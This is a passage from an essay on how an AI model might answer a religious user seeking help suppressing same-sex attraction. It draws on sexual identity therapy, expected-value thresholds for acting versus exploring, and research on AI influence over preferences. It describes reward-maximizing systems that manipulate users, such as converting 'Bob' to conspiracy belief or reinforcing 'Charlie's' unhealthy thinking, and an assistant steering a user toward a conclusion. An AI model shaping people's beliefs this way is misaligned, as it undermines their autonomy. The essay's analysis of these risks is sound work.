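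If the client continues, psychotherapy supports him while he decides. A therapist who feels disappointed by his choice, or tries to talk him out of it, should consult a colleague and consider referring him. In the last phase, the client tries living by what he has chosen. He may spend more time with people who support his choice and less around people and places connected with the identity he doesn't want. Throckmorton and Yarhouse think it can be very valuable for a client to try one way of living and decide against it, as some do. They judge the therapy by the client's satisfaction and mental health, not by any change in attraction.

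The evidence for this model is thin. Throckmorton and Yarhouse tell clients that no well-designed, controlled study has tested the outcomes of sexual identity therapy, gay-affirming therapy or attempts to change orientation. *First Do No Harm* (2021) notes that therapists still had little specific guidance on helping clients with such conflicts, and offers another framework. The case for the model is mostly that it avoids the known problems of change efforts and doesn't require the therapist to decide what the client should believe.

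Parts of the 2008 text are also outdated. It lists efforts to modify orientation among the available interventions and cites Spitzer's interviews as evidence of modest benefits. Spitzer disowned his conclusion four years later. The text also approvingly quotes the psychologist Douglas Haldeman's view that people who choose conversion therapy "must not be discouraged". An assistant that copied the consent phase today would have to give the newer evidence, which is much less favorable.

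An assistant also can't refer Larry to a colleague with different values, because another copy of the same model would share its values. It can suggest a human therapist instead. The assistant may also be talking to a sixteen-year-old boy, and Throckmorton and Yarhouse advise particular caution with adolescents, who may report a change in their sexuality or religion mainly to please their families.

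### A sample reply

An assistant that followed the therapists' model might answer Larry's message about being addicted to his neighbor like this:

> That sounds exhausting, and it sounds as if you've been dealing with it alone. I don't want to give you a plan for killing the attraction, because they almost never work. In a survey of more than 1,600 current and former Mormons, fewer than 4 percent of those who had tried to change their orientation said it had changed at all. Some people say that trying hurt them. Thinking about someone all day isn't necessarily an addiction, and doctors don't consider attraction to men an illness. What you do about it is up to you. Some men in your position stay single because of their faith. Others date men, and some of them are religious too. What do you expect to happen if your family finds out? If you were sure they'd still love you, would you still think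 something was wrong? You don't have to tell anyone before you're ready. If you might lose your home, we can work on that first. And if you've been thinking about hurting yourself, I hope you'll tell me, or call or text 988 if you're in the U.S.

The assistant refuses early and openly, so Larry won't mistake its questions for the start of the plan he wanted. But a frightened man may then stop reading and look for a website that promises a cure. An assistant that asked its questions first might keep him talking longer, but only by letting him think it would eventually do as he asked.

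The two questions are meant to separate fear from belief. If Larry says he would be fine as long as his parents were, the assistant can talk with him about his parents and where he could live. If he says that God intended sex for marriage between a man and a woman, the assistant can take him at his word and ask whether he wants help keeping that rule.

Victor needs a different reply. In its first message, an assistant could help him block the betting sites. It could ask about his debts and his wife afterwards.

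### When to act and when to explore

Since Throckmorton and Yarhouse allow a client to withdraw from some of his social circle, an assistant can't reject every request to help with this. Suppose Larry has made three gay friends since his dinner with the colleague's uncle. He asks the assistant to write messages ending the friendships because he thinks they sustain his attraction to men. The assistant can write the messages now or talk through the wish with him first.

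Let *q* be the probability that Larry would still have the same wish if he had accurate information and were safe from being thrown out. The payoffs below are invented.

| | The wish would survive | The wish would not survive |
|---|---|---|
| Write the messages now | 10 | −30 |
| Explore first | 6 | 8 |

If the wish wouldn't survive, Larry loses three friends he would have wanted to keep by acting on it. Exploring the wish lets him keep them and find out what he wants. If the wish would survive, exploring it only delays what he wants, so it is slightly worse than acting.

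Each option's expected value is the average of its two payoffs, weighted by their probabilities:

- Acting: 10*q* − 30(1 − *q*) = 40*q* − 30
- Exploring: 6*q* + 8(1 − *q*) = 8 − 2*q*

Acting is better when 40*q* − 30 > 8 − 2*q*, that is, when *q* is greater than 38/42, or about 0.90.

Suppose that blocking the sites for Victor is worth 10 if his wish would survive and only −2 if it wouldn't, because he could remove the block. Exploring is worth 3 either way. If *q* is the probability that his wish would survive, blocking them has an expected value of 12*q* − 2, which exceeds 3 when *q* is above 5/12, or about 0.42.

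The general rule depends on two differences. Let *L* be how much worse acting is than exploring if the wish would not survive, and let *D* be how much worse exploring is than acting if it would. If both are positive, acting is better when *q* exceeds *L*/(*L* + *D*). For Larry, *L* is 38 and *D* is 4, and for Victor they are 5 and 7. Changing the payoffs can move the threshold a long way:

| Situation | Acting, if the wish would or would not survive | Exploring, if the wish would or would not survive | Act if *q* exceeds |
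|---|---|---|---|
| Larry, as above | 10 or −30 | 6 or 8 | 0.90 |
| Larry's friends would gladly take him back | 10 or −5 | 6 or 8 | 0.76 |
| Larry's father will throw him out on Sunday unless he drops the friends | 10 or −30 | −10 or −8 | 0.52 |
| Victor, as above | 10 or −2 | 3 or 3 | 0.42 |
| Victor will lose another $2,000 while exploring | 10 or −2 | −5 or 3 | 0.25 |
| Victor's block is permanent and also cuts off his bank | 10 or −20 | 3 or 3 | 0.77 |

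Much of the original gap between the two men's thresholds comes from how easily each could undo his decision. The thresholds would be about the same if Larry's friends would take him back and Victor's block were permanent and cut off his bank. An assistant could therefore offer to write that Larry needs a few weeks to himself, which he could take back much more easily than a goodbye.

The father's ultimatum also lowers the threshold, because Larry may be right to protect his home even if he would never give up his friends in safer circumstances. Finding him somewhere else to live would raise it again.

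Nobody has measured *q* for anyone. It is probably high for Victor, since few people who knew the odds and had nothing to hide would want to keep losing money they can't afford to lose. For Larry, an assistant would rarely have grounds after a few messages to put *q* above 0.90. It might have grounds to do so for Joseph, given how he came to choose celibacy. If Joseph asked for help declining an ex-boyfriend's invitations, the assistant could simply help.

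The formula can also hide a designer's opinions. Someone who strongly disapproved of ending gay friendships could replace −30 with −300, which raises the threshold to almost 0.99. *q* matters only if the plan would do some good when the wish survives. A plan to remove the attraction would almost certainly fail, so acting might be worth −5 even if the wish survived. Exploring would then be better whether or not the wish survived, and no value of *q* could justify the plan.

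### The influence problem

The calculation treats *q* as a fact about Larry that the assistant can estimate, but the assistant's questions may change it. Reviewing research on how people form preferences, Kanwal and Tran conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". People are more likely to favor a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. The order of survey questions also affects people's answers.

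If the assistant asked a hundred men like Larry what they would miss about their friends, 40 might still want to end the friendships afterwards. If it asked another hundred what their church would think of those friends, 95 might still want to. With a threshold of 0.90 for both groups, it would write the messages only for the second, and the difference would come from its own choice of question.

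Carroll and colleagues model this problem formally. Researchers usually represent what a person wants with a single *reward function*, which assigns a score to each thing an AI system does. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the scores depend on the person's "cognitive state", which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and the system's actions can change that state. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He scores the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he then scores each later exposure at +100. The total is positive after three exposures, so a system that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time of each exposure will convert him.

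Using only the person's original scores doesn't solve the problem. If Bob was already a believer when the system learned his scores, it will keep him a believer and pull him back if he starts to doubt. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns what he likes. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, although he would otherwise have come to question them. Larry's morning reminders could have the same effect.

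*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a system that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to the person the user may become. In the paper's model, stronger anchoring to past preferences left people worse off overall, although faster updating could offset some of the harm. An assistant that remembers Larry's wish could therefore let it expire after a month and ask him again.

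Carroll and colleagues note that a different story about Bob could make the same influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics. They conclude that the formal structure may not be enough to determine what the system should do. Deference has the same difficulty with Mimi and Larry. Their model also cannot directly express a preference about moving from one cognitive state to another, so it can represent Larry's second-order desire only indirectly.

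The most cautious of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare allows a system to act only if the person would consider the result at least as good as inaction from every cognitive state he could reach. If Larry came to accept being gay, he would object to the messages ending his friendships, and if he became more devout, he might object to the questions that could have led him to that acceptance. The assistant might then have to do nothing, which is why Kanwal and Tran criticize the objective. Doing nothing isn't clearly safe for Larry either, since he may be thinking of suicide.

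Kanwal and Tran think influence is unavoidable, so the July 2026 version of their paper proposes a cap on how far a system may shift someone's preferences in a single step, and another on the total shift over a period. These caps could keep an assistant from talking Larry out of his religion in one night. But Larry could also change his mind quickly after learning a single true fact, such as that his mother guessed years ago and doesn't care. The assistant can't tell these cases apart by the size of the change alone; it also has to know what caused the change.

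They also require that the person not be too dissatisfied when looking back at the end of the period. Carroll and colleagues had already pointed out that relying on this final evaluation is flawed because the system may have produced it. For example, Larry might approve a year later whether an assistant had persuaded him that he is disgusting or that his church is a fraud.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. It argues that developers need to understand the mechanism behind a change to tell which kind it is. Larry's change of mind looks legitimate if it came from getting to know the uncle and his partner, but not if it came from an assistant asking him the same leading question nine nights in a row.

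This kind of influence is hard to detect in real conversations, because a man whose values have shifted may see nothing to complain about. In their study of conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues detected no case in which a user had actually adopted a value judgment that wasn't his own, but they warn that such cases may leave no trace.

Developers could still test for this by randomizing the order of the questions about fear and belief and comparing how many users keep their original wish. If the order makes a large difference, the assistant shouldn't treat the answers as settled views. With a single user, it can explain why it is asking, choose questions that could lead to either answer, and ask them again a week later, when his father's latest joke may affect him less.

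### The charge of paternalism

Larry is 26, and he asked for a plan. He could fairly object that an assistant is treating him like a child if it answers with statistics and questions. The strength of his objection depends on whether the assistant is refusing to carry out the plan, giving him information, or steering him.

If the assistant refuses, Larry can still block Ted's number in a few seconds and write his own reminders. But one AI model may talk to millions of people, so its refusal withholds more help than one therapist's does, which is a reason to refuse as little as possible. Blocking a phone number is an ordinary request, and Larry can easily unblock it, so the assistant could do it without asking why. It should decline to send him daily messages about how shameful his attraction is, because they would add to his shame. It should also tell him that it is declining, because giving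 him deliberately weak reminders instead would deceive him.

Giving Larry information he didn't ask for treats him as someone who can use it. Throckmorton and Yarhouse have therapists provide it before the client agrees to anything, so that the choice is informed. But repeating the 4 percent figure every time Larry mentions Ted would be pressure. Once is usually enough, unless he asks again or has misunderstood. The assistant also has to include facts that may not favor coming out. For example, some celibate religious people report good mental health, and a son who depends on hostile parents could lose his home.

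Steering means choosing facts and questions to bring Larry to a conclusion the assistant has already picked. The charge of paternalism is fair here, even if the conclusion is that he should accept himself. An assistant steers if it asks about his fears but never about his beliefs, or if it introduces him only to gay men who have left their churches. Throckmorton and Yarhouse's rule that therapists should not try to persuade clients how to weigh faith against sexuality is a good safeguard, but it doesn't make the therapist neutral. Larry's pastor may think that calling the attraction healthy already takes a side. Some therapists have the opposite worry, and doubt that anyone should do anything but help such clients accept being gay.

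Larry might ask for help again six months later, when he has somewhere else to live and friends he can talk to. He knows that the attraction will probably stay, and it no longer disgusts him. He still believes that sex outside marriage between a man and a woman is wrong, and he wants help filling his Friday nights so that he won't end up at Ted's. The assistant should help him plan them. If it asked more questions each time he gave an answer its designers disliked, it would be steering him.
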